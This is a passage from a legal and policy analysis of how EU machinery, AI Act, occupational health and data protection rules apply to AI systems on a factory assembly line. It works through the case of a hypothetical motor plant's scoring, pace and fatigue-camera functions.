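The supplier still has to consider failures. A bug in the pace function might make the line lurch forward while someone is reaching into it. If a separate device limits the line's speed, the bug is probably harmless and the pace function does not count as a safety component. Without that device, it could count as one. Neither case covers the main harm to workers, which arises when the pace function works as the plant intended and speeds up the line, and fewer people can keep up.

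The scoring function is excluded for similar reasons. The fatigue camera is harder to classify. If its supplier advertises it as a way to prevent accidents, it seems to serve a safety function. Such advertising may help sales, but the supplier's lawyers might advise against it because it could bring the camera under the law. Classification also depends on whether the camera is part of a machine. A camera that only alerts a supervisor may not be a component of any machine, whereas one that slows the robot arm when the worker looks tired probably is.

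Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, advise companies to classify AI systems early in borderline cases, such as those between assistance functions and safety-critical control systems, because classification affects market access and liability. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) should help with such cases, but the Commission published them in May 2026, before the new definition became law.

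### The politics of double regulation

The Commission's Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have amended the AI Act and an aviation law but not the Machinery Regulation. The machinery transfer was added during the negotiations, which ended in a deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved the text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

The machinery industry had lobbied for simpler rules, and the government of Germany, which has Europe's largest machine-building industry, supported its complaint about double regulation. The complaint has some merit, because a robot maker would have had to apply two laws to the same stop function, with two definitions of a safety component and two sets of unfinished standards. According to EUROGIP, a manufacturer should now need only one conformity assessment. This matters most to small firms that sell a few specialised machines a year.

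But the AI Act already allowed companies to combine much of this work, for example by including AI risks in their existing risk assessments and quality systems. In recital 37 of the Omnibus, the legislators wrote that the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them", but in recital 42 they wrote that it might overlap with the Machinery Regulation. They justified the special treatment by "the specific nature of machinery and the machinery sector", without explaining why a robot should be treated differently from a lift. The sector's political influence probably explains this better than any technical difference.

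Parts of the industry also wanted to delay the machinery rules. In September 2025, the industry paper *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025) asked for more time on the Machinery Regulation's provisions on both subjects. *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), published by CECIMO, the European machine tool association, repeated the request for cybersecurity. Its signatories did not expect the relevant standards until late 2026, which would leave firms only weeks to apply them. This is a real difficulty, but if the industry had won both the transfer and the delay for AI, new machines could have been sold for some time without any rules written for AI.

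The ETUC argued against the transfer in an August 2026 article for Social Europe. The article describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake never engages. The driver brakes just in time, but there is no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The article argues that the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to the AI Act's, and that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

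The second point is correct. The first is somewhat overstated, since the Regulation requires records of safety decisions, at least for self-evolving systems. But manufacturers must produce these records only if an authority gives reasons for requesting them, and only to show that the machine complies. The driver and the safety representative would still have no records to look at, so the ETUC's example is still a good one.

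The ETUC also fears that any further narrowing of "safety component" could exclude the forklift's brake. The brake should qualify under the definition the legislators adopted, because its purpose is to prevent collisions. A supplier that called it driver assistance would find it hard to argue that an emergency brake serves solely to assist the driver.

EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, raised a broader objection in *AI Omnibus deal*. It argued that machinery law may cover physical safety, but that AI in machines can also affect work pace, task allocation, monitoring and workers' ability to challenge decisions. These effects may be harder to capture if companies describe such systems as optimisation or efficiency tools. The pace function is a good example. But the transfer removes the AI Act's requirements only for systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1). The Act also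 has a separate list of high-risk uses, including some in employment, and a system on that list stays under the Act even if it is part of a machine. The requirements for listed systems apply from 2 December 2027. EDRi's objection is therefore strongest for software that affects workers but is not on the list.

The legislators reply to both groups that they moved the duties rather than dropping them. The law partly supports this, because the Commission must ensure "a level of protection consistent with" the AI Act. EUROGIP accepts that this is the aim but notes that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

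### What only the delegated acts will show

The Commission must ensure that the "relevant" AI Act requirements "are reflected" in the Machinery Regulation. Both terms leave room for judgement. The Commission could copy the AI Act's rules on training data and human oversight almost word for word, or write one general sentence on each and leave the rest to standards.

Requirements that protect rights may be the hardest to carry over, because Annex III is about health and safety. A requirement to address bias in the stop function would be easy to include, since a model that recognises some workers' hands less reliably than others is dangerous. A requirement that protects only privacy or dignity would fit less well.

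The list of articles to carry over does not include Article 26 of the AI Act, which sets out the duties of deployers. For a high-risk system at work, these duties include assigning competent people to oversee it and telling workers about it. The Machinery Regulation places its duties on those who make, import or sell machines, so a new design requirement can hardly replace a duty on the employer. Unless the Commission finds another way, the motor plant will have no such duties under the AI Act for its stop function.

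It is also unclear whether frozen models will benefit. If the supplier can assess its frozen stop function without a notified body, the function might not count as high-risk under Article 6(1), in which case the delegated acts would not cover it. The Commission could reduce this uncertainty by explaining what "self-evolving" means.

Parliament and the Council will have two months to object to each act, or four if either asks for more time, and they can only accept or reject it as a whole. The Commission therefore has to finish by about spring 2028. In August 2026 the ETUC was still asking the Commission to set a timetable and involve unions and safety experts. The Commission must consult experts chosen by national governments, but unions have no guaranteed place among them.

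Even a faithful transfer would do little about the pace of work, because the delegated acts have to cover AI that is a safety component or is itself a machine, and a separate program that only makes a production line more productive is neither.

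## What the AI Act requires when AI is used on workers

Machine safety law mostly does not cover software that ranks workers or assigns their tasks. The AI Act covers some of this software directly, because its list of high-risk uses includes employment. The duties for high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027. A ban on inferring workers' emotions and a fairly weak training duty have applied since February 2025.

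### Which workplace systems count as high-risk

The list is in Annex III of the Act, and its fourth point covers employment. In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, that point covers AI systems intended to:

- recruit or select people, for example by targeting job adverts, filtering applications or evaluating candidates
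- make decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship, promotion or dismissal
- allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics
- monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour

As with safety components, the purpose the supplier states in its sales material and manual determines the classification. If a supplier advertises a program to managers as a way to spot slow workers, that purpose counts even if the manual describes the program only as production planning.

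An AI system stays on the high-risk list even when, as employers often point out, a manager makes the final decision. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission wrote that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it does not change what the system is for. In *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, Angene (2026) gives employers the same warning about tools that materially influence employment decisions.

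The Commission also reads the recruitment category broadly. It counts a system as evaluating candidates if the system appreciably influences the decision, for example by ranking them. Its examples include a camera system that tests the eyesight and reaction speed of would-be pilots. A motor plant's AI system for testing applicants' dexterity would probably fall in the category too. A program that only turns a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications into a job description would be exempt, but not if it chose the qualifications itself.

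### The exceptions, and why profiling rules them out

Under Article 6(3), a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. It has to meet one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
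- It prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

The Commission wants authorities to interpret these conditions narrowly. Sorting documents into fixed folders is a procedural task, but scoring or ranking them is not. A system that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than prepare for the decision.

The supplier judges for itself whether its system qualifies. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, although the Omnibus reduced the information it has to register. A national authority can overrule that judgment and must fine any supplier that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

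None of the exceptions applies if the system profiles people. Profiling, a term from data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's performance at work, health, reliability, behaviour or other personal aspects. Nearly all software that assesses individual workers does this, so in employment the exceptions will mostly cover administrative tools, such as a program that files training certificates by type.

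The scoring function at the hypothetical assembly station is clearly high-risk because it evaluates each worker's performance and its score determines who gets which task. Its supplier can't use the exceptions to that classification because the function profiles workers. Splitting it into an error log and a separate ranking program wouldn't change the classification, since the Commission treats systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual.

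The pace function is probably not high-risk, because it sets a speed for the line and does not choose tasks for particular people. A union could reasonably argue that the speed of work is one of the "terms" of a working relationship, or that recent completion times at a station with one worker measure that worker's performance. But the supplier can answer that employment contracts rarely specify line speed and that the software uses the times to plan production, regardless of who is working.

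The answer changes if the plant uses the completion times to rank its workers. Under Article 25, a company that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. The original supplier normally has to help with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A careful supplier will put that in the manual, so a company that adds a ranking table could face more legal work than it expected.

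### Why the law treats tiredness differently from anger

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers selling a system for this purpose and using one. A worker's consent doesn't make such a system legal.

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as facial expressions or voice. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices also limit the ban on inferring emotions at work to systems that use biometric data. The ban therefore covers software that infers anger from a worker's voice, but not from the text of their emails.

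The Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. Recital 18 lists happiness, anger and shame among the emotions and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Its example is systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. The exclusion makes sense for a lorry driver, because falling asleep at the wheel can kill people and drooping eyelids are better evidence of sleepiness than a frown is of anger.

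The distinction between detecting emotion and detecting tiredness is harder to justify in a factory. Legislators supported the ban partly on the grounds that emotion recognition is unreliable and intrusive, especially where one side has much more power. Detecting tiredness with a camera also relies on facial cues, which can produce false results for someone with naturally heavy eyelids. A supervisor can also hold apparent tiredness against a worker as easily as apparent boredom.

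The ban therefore doesn't cover the fatigue camera at the assembly station, as long as the camera detects only fatigue. If the supplier added a reading for frustration or low motivation, the ban would apply. It is less certain whether the camera is high-risk. It watches a worker continuously and sends its readings to a supervisor, which looks like behaviour monitoring, but the supplier could argue that it detects a physical state and doesn't evaluate anyone's performance. The monitoring category probably covers it, particularly if the sales material mentions productivity or shift planning.

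The medical and safety exception is narrow. According to the Commission's 2025 guidelines, it does not allow general monitoring of stress at work, and systems intended to detect burnout or depression in employees remain prohibited. Industry 5.0's enabling technologies included tools for tracking employees' mental strain and stress, and some of these may now be illegal in a factory if they infer emotional stress from a worker's face, voice or pulse.

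Emotion recognition that does meet the exception is not free of duties. Annex III lists it separately as high-risk, in its point on biometrics.

### What the supplier and the employer must do

The supplier of a high-risk system must do most of the technical work. It must assess risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, use suitable training data, check for bias, write documentation and instructions, and design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight. For employment systems, the supplier checks its own compliance, without an outside testing body.

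The supplier's risk assessment could cover stress, since stress can harm health. But under Article 9(3), the supplier only has to address risks it can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. The supplier of the scoring function might have to make sure it doesn't count defective parts against workers. The supplier has no say over how many people work on the line or whether the lowest scorers lose their bonus.

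The employer's duties are mostly in Article 26:

- **Instructions.** It must take measures to ensure that it uses the system as the supplier's instructions specify.
- **Oversight.** It must assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support to oversee the system.
- **Data.** Where it controls the data going into the system, it must make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative.
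- **Monitoring.** It must watch how the system works, report serious incidents, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.
- **Logs.** It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.
- **Information.** Before using the system at work, it must tell the affected workers and their representatives that they will be subject to it.
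- **Cooperation.** It must cooperate with the authorities, and use the supplier's information for any data protection impact assessment that it has to carry out.

The oversight duty could make a difference at the assembly station. A supervisor who is not allowed to overrule a score lacks the required authority, and ten seconds to check each assignment is arguably too little support. But Article 26(3) leaves employers free to organise their own resources, so the plant decides how much time the supervisor gets.

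The duty to suspend use of a system that poses a risk is the closest the Act comes to a well-being rule for employers. If a plant's doctor reports that several workers have developed anxiety since an AI system began scoring them, the plant may have to stop using the system and notify the supplier and the authority. The Act takes its definition of risk from EU product law, which covers workplace health and safety, but only where the danger goes beyond what is "reasonable and acceptable" for the intended use. The Act sets no threshold for acceptable stress, so in practice the employer is the first to judge whether its own system exceeds that standard.

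The duty to inform in Article 26(7) requires less. The employer must tell workers that they will be subject to the system, following national procedures where these exist. The paragraph doesn't require the employer to explain which errors affect a worker's score or by how much. A notice saying that an AI system will score assembly work from Monday might be enough. A separate paragraph requires the employer to inform people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them, but this adds little for workers who have already read the notice.

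Workers can learn more under Article 86, but only after a decision has been made. A worker can ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies if the employer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the worker, and the worker believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

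A dismissal would qualify for an explanation under Article 86. A single day on the worst task probably wouldn't, but months of it with a lower bonus might. Article 86 improves on the 2021 Industry 5.0 brief by naming who must explain, but it covers fewer decisions and gives workers no right to have a bad decision changed.

### December 2027, and the systems that may escape it

The high-risk rules for employment were due to apply from 2 August 2026. With the Omnibus, the European Union postponed them by 16 months because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 86 was not itself postponed, but it depends on the classification of high-risk systems, and those classification rules were delayed. Workers therefore most likely can't use Article 86 until December 2027 either.

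Even then, the high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market or in service before that date only if their design later changes significantly (Article 111(2)). The legislators explained in the Omnibus that if one unit of a model was on the market or in service by then, later units with the same design are exempt too. A supplier could therefore sell the first copy of a scoring program in November 2027 and sell the same program to the motor plant in 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

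The legislators described this grace period as a way to give suppliers time, but the article refers to "operators", a term that includes employers. On that wording, Article 26 would not require the motor plant to tell its workers about the older program or to assign anyone to oversee it.

Frequent updates may bring some older systems under the rules, since few suppliers leave their software unchanged for years. The legislators equated a significant change with a "substantial modification", which is roughly one that the supplier did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. Older systems never had such an assessment, so it will be hard to say what their suppliers had planned for. The ban on inferring emotions has no such grace period, so it covers older systems too.

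### From ensuring AI literacy to supporting it

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 applies to AI systems whether or not they are high-risk. It may be the only duty the motor plant has under the Act for the pace function.

AI literacy means the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and to recognise its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The original Article 4 required suppliers and employers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of literacy among their staff and others who operated AI systems for them. Since 27 July 2026, they have instead had to "take measures to support the development" of literacy. Under the new text, they don't have to guarantee a particular level for any individual.

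The old duty was already weak, since a company could always say that it had done its best. But an inspector could at least ask whether a supervisor understood the scores well enough to question them. Under the new wording, a company can point to the measures it took, and a short online course might well be enough, regardless of what people learned. Companies must still take account of their staff's knowledge and experience, and of the people on whom they use the system.

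The Omnibus says that strict duties did not suit every company and particularly burdened smaller ones. This is a fair concern for a workshop with eight employees and one AI tool. Legislators could have kept the stronger duty for large employers, but they weakened it for everyone. The Omnibus also says that AI literacy should be a strategic priority "regardless of regulatory obligations and potential sanctions". The Commission and national governments must now support companies' efforts, and the Commission must publish practical examples.

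The change weakens the promise of skills made throughout the strategy papers, because the one general training duty in the AI Act no longer refers to a level that workers should reach. It was also never clear that the duty covered the assembler, because it focuses on people who operate and use AI systems for the company. That describes the supervisor who reads the scores much better than the assembler who is scored.

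For high-risk systems, the oversight duty partly makes up for this, since the people overseeing them must have the necessary training. From December 2027, that will help supervisors and perhaps some technicians, but it won't help an assembler move to a better job.

### Who checks, and what a breach can cost

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the Act, with powers much like those they have over machines. A company normally has at most 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules. Under Article 82, an authority can also require action on a high-risk system that complies with every rule but still endangers people's health. An authority could use this power against a scoring program that made workers ill, though it would need evidence that the program caused the illness.

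The Commission's AI Office supervises some providers instead, mainly those that build a system on their own general-purpose AI model. Employers that only use such a system remain under national supervision. If a large AI developer supplied the scoring function, the plant's workers might have to deal with both the AI Office and a national authority about the same score.

Anyone, including a union, who believes a company has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the Act does not require it to decide each one. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can get documents through the authority. Before the Omnibus, Article 77 let them request documents directly. They keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

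Glacis' *Is Employment AI High-Risk Under EU AI Act?*, a vendor's guide, gives a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking the employment rules, and €35 million or 7% for using a banned system. In each case, the higher amount applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized firms.

The Omnibus extended the lower cap on fines for employment breaches to "small mid-caps", companies that are too large to count as small firms but have fewer than 750 employees. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine falls from €15 million to €3 million. The extension does not cover fines for banned systems.

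The AI Act sets these fines for breaches of the employer's duties in Article 26, but not for breaches of the AI literacy duty or the right to an explanation. Any penalty for those depends on national law.

The May 2026 draft guidance covers only which systems are high-risk, and guidance on companies' duties will follow (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities are expected to follow them. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

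### No limit on the pace of work

None of these duties limits how fast a person has to work. A high-risk system can set demanding targets if its supplier has documented and tested it, a competent person oversees it and the workers know about it. The authority's powers over health risks could help in severe cases, but only after someone has shown harm.

Whether the Act applies also depends on the technology. If the plant replaced its scoring model with a spreadsheet that counts errors under fixed rules, the spreadsheet would probably not be an AI system. The employer would then have no duties under the Act, even though the lowest scorers would still get the worst tasks.

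Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers, but not to negotiate with them or wait for a reply, so the Act itself does not give workers a say. Any stronger rights that national law gives worker representatives continue to apply.

The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 is perhaps the most useful duty that private manufacturers generally do not have. An organisation that has to carry one out must describe who the system will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. From December 2027, a public hospital that uses AI to score its nurses must carry out the assessment, but a private motor plant that scores its assemblers need not.

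Defenders of the Act can reply that it is a single-market law and was never meant to be a labour code. Article 2(11) also leaves governments and unions free to adopt stronger protections for workers, so a company can't claim that the Act exempts it from a stricter national rule on how employers use AI.

Article 2(11) leaves governments and collective agreements free to protect workers better than the Act does, which is a good answer to the complaint that the Act blocks better protection. It does less for a worker in a country with few collective agreements and a government that has no plans to act. The article has applied since February 2025, so governments can already use this freedom. For example, a government could require employers to tell workers about scoring systems now instead of waiting until December 2027.

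The Commission could make a smaller change itself. Article 7 lets it add uses to the employment category by delegated act if they are at least as risky as those already listed. It must consider how dependent people are on the result and how much power the user has over them. Both factors favour adding software that sets the pace of a production line, since an assembler cannot opt out of the line's speed. The motor plant would then have to monitor the pace function, tell workers about it and suspend it if it endangered their health, but it could still run the line at 60 motors an hour.

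## What health and safety law and data protection law already require of employers

The motor plant can run its line at 60 motors an hour without breaking the AI Act, but health and safety law still requires it to address how that speed affects its workers. This duty applies whether software, a supervisor or a conveyor belt sets the pace. Data protection law also limits what the plant may record about its workers and what it may do with the records.

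### A well-being duty from 1989

The *Council Directive of 12 June 1989* (Council of the European Union, 1989), usually known as the Framework Directive, is the main EU law on health and safety at work. Article 5 requires employers to ensure workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work". Article 6 requires them to follow principles that include adapting the work to the individual, with a view to "alleviating monotonous work and work at a predetermined work-rate" and reducing their effects on health.

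In 2021 European Commission officials presented adapting production to the worker as a central idea of Industry 5.0, but it had already been a principle of EU law for more than 30 years. Machine builders have a similar ergonomics duty when they design a production line, but the employer's duty to adapt work to the worker lasts as long as the line runs. It therefore also covers the line's speed, the number of people on the shift and their breaks.

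Employers must also consult workers or their representatives about the safety and health consequences of new technology when planning and introducing it. This goes further than the AI Act, which only requires employers to inform workers, and only about high-risk systems. The plant has to consult its workers about the pace function even if the software is not AI, but it doesn't have to follow their advice.

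Because this law is a directive, the plant's duties come from the national law that implements it. Governments must ensure "adequate controls and supervision", normally through a labour inspectorate, and they also set the penalties.

### How a risk assessment would treat the pace function

Every employer must have an assessment of the risks to its workers' safety and health. In 2001 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case against Italy, that employers must assess all risks and that these change as work changes. The assessment must therefore cover stress, even though the word does not appear among the employer's duties. For example, an assessment of work with a robot arm is incomplete if it leaves out the strain of keeping up with the arm.

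That strain is a psychosocial risk. A common way to look for such risks is the demand-control model, which the sociologist Robert Karasek published in 1979. It predicts the most strain where work is demanding and people have little control over how they do it. The pace function increases demands by giving workers less time per motor, and it reduces their control because they can no longer work ahead to gain a pause.

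Monitoring can also cause stress. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites a Eurofound study that associates algorithmic performance monitoring with more job strain and exhaustion. This association doesn't prove that the monitoring caused the strain, since firms that monitor closely may also push people hard. But it is a good enough reason to ask in a risk assessment whether monitoring is causing strain.

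The plant would first work out who is exposed, including night shifts and temporary staff. It could then run an anonymous survey before the software goes live and again a few months later. In the invented figures used earlier, fewer workers after the change could keep up without rushing or vary their speed. Together with sick leave and error records, those survey results would be fairly strong evidence of a problem.

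The Directive's principles also help to rank the remedies, because employers should avoid risks where they can, combat the rest at source, and put collective measures before individual ones. Capping line speed, or keeping a small stock of parts between stations so that people can work ahead again, therefore takes priority over a stress management course, and a meditation app would not be enough on its own.

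### Why the duty is weak in practice

The law sets no limit on the pace of work like the one for noise. The Directive includes only the aim of "alleviating" work at a set rate. An employer can claim to have done this by rotating workers between stations, and an inspector has no numerical limit to check that claim against. The Court of Justice also declined to treat employers' general duty as absolute. In 2007 it rejected the Commission's complaint that the United Kingdom had limited that duty to what was "reasonably practicable".

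The second weakness is that inspections have become less common. *First findings of the Fourth European Survey of Enterprises* presents the results of a 2024 survey by EU-OSHA, the EU's health and safety agency, of 41,458 workplaces with at least five staff. In 2014, 49% of workplaces in the EU said that a labour inspector had visited in the previous three years, compared with 41% in 2019 and 40% in 2024. Most of the fall had happened by 2019, and the share has since risen in some countries, such as Portugal, where it went from 33% to 40%. Inspectors who do visit may also spend their time checking machine guards and fire exits rather than AI systems.

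The survey also shows that many employers leave digital technology out of their risk assessments. Although 76% of workplaces assess risks regularly, only 43% have an assessment that covers digital technology. The figure is 29% in Germany and 24% in France. These figures look worse than they are, because for most workplaces digital technology means computers and phones. In answers to separate questions, only 7% reported using AI and 7% reported using systems that monitor workers' performance or behaviour. The survey's first findings don't show whether workplaces that use AI or monitoring systems assess the risks better than others.

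A quarter of workplaces reported none of the psychosocial risk factors on the survey's list, and this answer was most common in manufacturing and agriculture. EU-OSHA's director, William Cockburn, quoted in Eurogip's *Community news* (2025), takes the figure to mean that these organisations do not recognise the risks. That is probably true of many, but the list includes dealing with difficult customers, patients and pupils, and a foundry has fewer of those. The person who knew most about health and safety at each site answered the survey, and that person may not be under the same time pressure as other workers.

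In a 2025 EU-OSHA survey of over 28,000 workers, 44% reported severe time pressure or overload, according to HSE Review's *One in three EU workers exposed to climate risks*. Nearly half (49%) thought that disclosing a mental health problem could harm their career, so an employer that waits for workers to come forward may not hear from many who are struggling.

The third weakness is that harm from stress is hard to trace to a cause. In its reply to a Commission consultation, the European Trade Union Confederation cites research estimating that psychosocial conditions at work contribute to about 6,000 deaths from heart disease and 5,000 suicides a year in the EU (ETUC, 2026). Researchers can make such estimates for a whole population, but nobody can tell whether the pace function caused one assembler's heart attack, because the assembler may also have smoked, slept badly or cared for a sick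 parent.

This matters a lot for compensation, where a worker usually has to show that the job caused the illness. It should matter less for prevention, because the employer has to assess and reduce risks before anyone falls ill. But an inspectorate with limited staff will tend to focus on problems with clear evidence, and a missing machine guard is much easier to prove than fatigue among workers.

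### Countries that name the risk

Some governments have made the general duty more specific. A 2020 Danish order has separate provisions on heavy workloads and time pressure. Since a 2014 reform, Belgian law has defined psychosocial risks by their sources, such as the organisation and content of the work, and has let workers formally ask a prevention adviser to look into them. Spain relies on general duties, but its labour inspectorate has had written criteria for psychosocial risks since 2021. Other countries have no specific rules.

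Under the Danish rule, an inspector at the motor plant could address time pressure directly, without first having to argue that the general duty includes it. Neither Denmark nor Belgium sets a maximum line speed.

It is hard to tell whether explicit rules on psychosocial risks change what companies do. In EU-OSHA's 2024 survey, 48% of Belgian and 47% of Danish workplaces used a psychologist, in-house or external, against an EU average of 21%. Only 14% of Belgian workplaces reported no psychosocial risk factors. But in Italy, where a 2008 decree also requires employers to assess work-related stress, 47% of workplaces reported no psychosocial risk factors, the highest share in the EU. Italian workplaces are among the most likely to carry out regular risk assessments (93%), so a legal duty to assess stress can apparently lead to many assessments that identify no psychosocial risks.

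Italy's decree also could not create a body like Denmark's TEKSAM, a consultancy that the industrial unions and employers run together. TEKSAM visits companies, surveys their staff and can report companies that break the rules to the authority. According to *Preventing psychosocial risks in Europe* (Carta, Skubiejūtė and colleagues, 2026), it covers about 230,000 workers in roughly 6,000 manufacturing companies. Carta and colleagues picked their cases as successful or innovative examples, so TEKSAM shows what is possible in a country with strong unions, not what usually happens. EU-OSHA's *Strategies and legislation on psychosocial risks in six European countries*, which compares Denmark and Belgium with four others, recommends stronger enforcement among other measures. A draft European Parliament report went further in April 2026 and called for a directive on psychosocial risks (Agence Europe,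 *Psychosocial risks at work*).

### What an employer may record

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied directly to employers across the EU since May 2018. It covers any information about an identifiable person, including assembly errors logged under a worker's name and usually those logged under a staff number.

An employer needs one of six legal grounds to use workers' personal data. One is consent, but it is rarely valid in employment because it must be freely given, and a worker who depends on the company for wages can hardly refuse. Workers can also withdraw consent at any time, so a plant could not rely on it to run a camera over a shared workstation. For monitoring, employers mostly rely on "legitimate interests". The company's interest must be genuine, the data must be necessary for it, and the worker's interests must not outweigh it.

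Even with a legal ground, the employer may collect only the personal data it needs and keep it only as long as necessary. Before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, it must carry out a data protection impact assessment. Such processing includes systematic, extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with serious effects on them. In the assessment, the employer must describe and justify the system and set out the risks to people and how it will reduce them. It must seek the views of workers or their representatives "where appropriate", and consult the data protection authority if the remaining risk is high. The AI Act does not require a private manufacturer to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, and the data protection assessment is the nearest equivalent.

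The best-known case on shop-floor monitoring concerns Amazon's French warehouses. Each worker had a scanner that recorded every item handled, and the company used the scans to measure each worker's quality, productivity and inactivity (European Data Protection Board, *Employee monitoring*). In December 2023 the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined Amazon's logistics subsidiary €32 million. It thought the company could run its warehouses without so much data on each person (Wolters Kluwer, *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*).

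Two years later, France's highest administrative court cut the fine to €15 million, as PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports. The court accepted three of the disputed indicators. One flagged items that a worker shelved less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, another flagged scanners idle for more than ten minutes, and the third covered the time just before and after breaks. But the court held that Amazon had broken the law by keeping all its quality and productivity indicators for 31 days without showing why it needed each of them for that long.

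The court's reasoning on the first indicator is the most relevant to a factory. It accepted the indicator because it was meant to catch handling errors and did not constrain how fast people worked. A court might be less likely to accept an indicator that pushed people to work faster, since its effect on working conditions would count against the employer. This is an inference from one French ruling, which courts in other countries do not have to follow.

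### When a score makes the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. It allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand that a human review the decision.

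A December 2023 ruling by the Court of Justice made it harder for employers to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a manager click "approve". The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated a score but left the loan decision to the bank. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew "strongly" on it. Lawyers can argue about how well this applies to a factory, but the reasoning fits a supervisor who nearly always follows the ranking on the screen.

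In the largest case about work, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for breaching Article 22 of the GDPR and the duty to inform people (EDPB, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent exclusion (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). The fine is the second-largest so far under the GDPR (Gore-Langton, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, 2026).

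The Uber fine shows that ETUC went too far in January 2026 when it wrote that workers' protection against harmful AI systems "is not enforceable at all". But the fine came six years after the 2020 complaint that a French human rights group brought for more than 170 drivers (CNIL's *Décisions automatisées*), and Uber has appealed. The case was also easy in one respect, because no human reviewed the decisions (Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*), whereas few factories dismiss people without human review.

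GDPR fines can be larger than those for breaking the AI Act's employment rules, but not larger than those for using a banned AI system. The maximum fine for breaching the GDPR's main principles or Article 22 is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, even for smaller firms. A manufacturer with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined €20 million, although the authority must keep the fine proportionate.

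Workers also have a right to see their data and, for decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, to get meaningful information about the logic involved. These rights already apply, whereas the AI Act's right to an explanation will most likely not apply until December 2027. But few workers seem to get access to their data. ETUC cites an EU opinion survey in which 62% of workers knew their employer used digital technology to manage them, but only 12% said they had been given access.

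On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR, in a bill separate from the AI omnibus that became law in July 2026. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Unions fear that employers would then automate important decisions without human control. Workers could still ask for a human review afterwards, but someone who has just lost a job may not be in a good position to do so. Employers must follow the current Article 22 unless Parliament and the Council adopt the changes.

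### National rules on workers' data

Under Article 88 of the GDPR, governments can adopt more specific rules on workers' data, by law or through collective agreements. The Court of Justice has set conditions for both.

In March 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on live-streamed school lessons in the German state of Hesse, where the ministry had not asked for the teachers' consent. The Court held that a national rule on employee data must add suitable protection for workers and not merely repeat the GDPR. Hesse's clause allowed employers to process whatever data were necessary for the employment, which adds very little to the GDPR. Germany's federal law has a nearly identical clause.

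In December 2024 the Court ruled on a case in which a German company had moved more of an employee's data to a server in the United States than its works council agreement on new personnel software allowed. The Court held that such agreements must also comply with the GDPR's general rules, and that judges can fully review whether the data processing is necessary. Worker representatives at the motor plant could therefore negotiate a one-week limit on keeping assembly scores, but signing an agreement would not make an unlawful camera lawful.

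### Both laws at the assembly station

| Function | Health and safety law | Data protection law |
|---|---|---|
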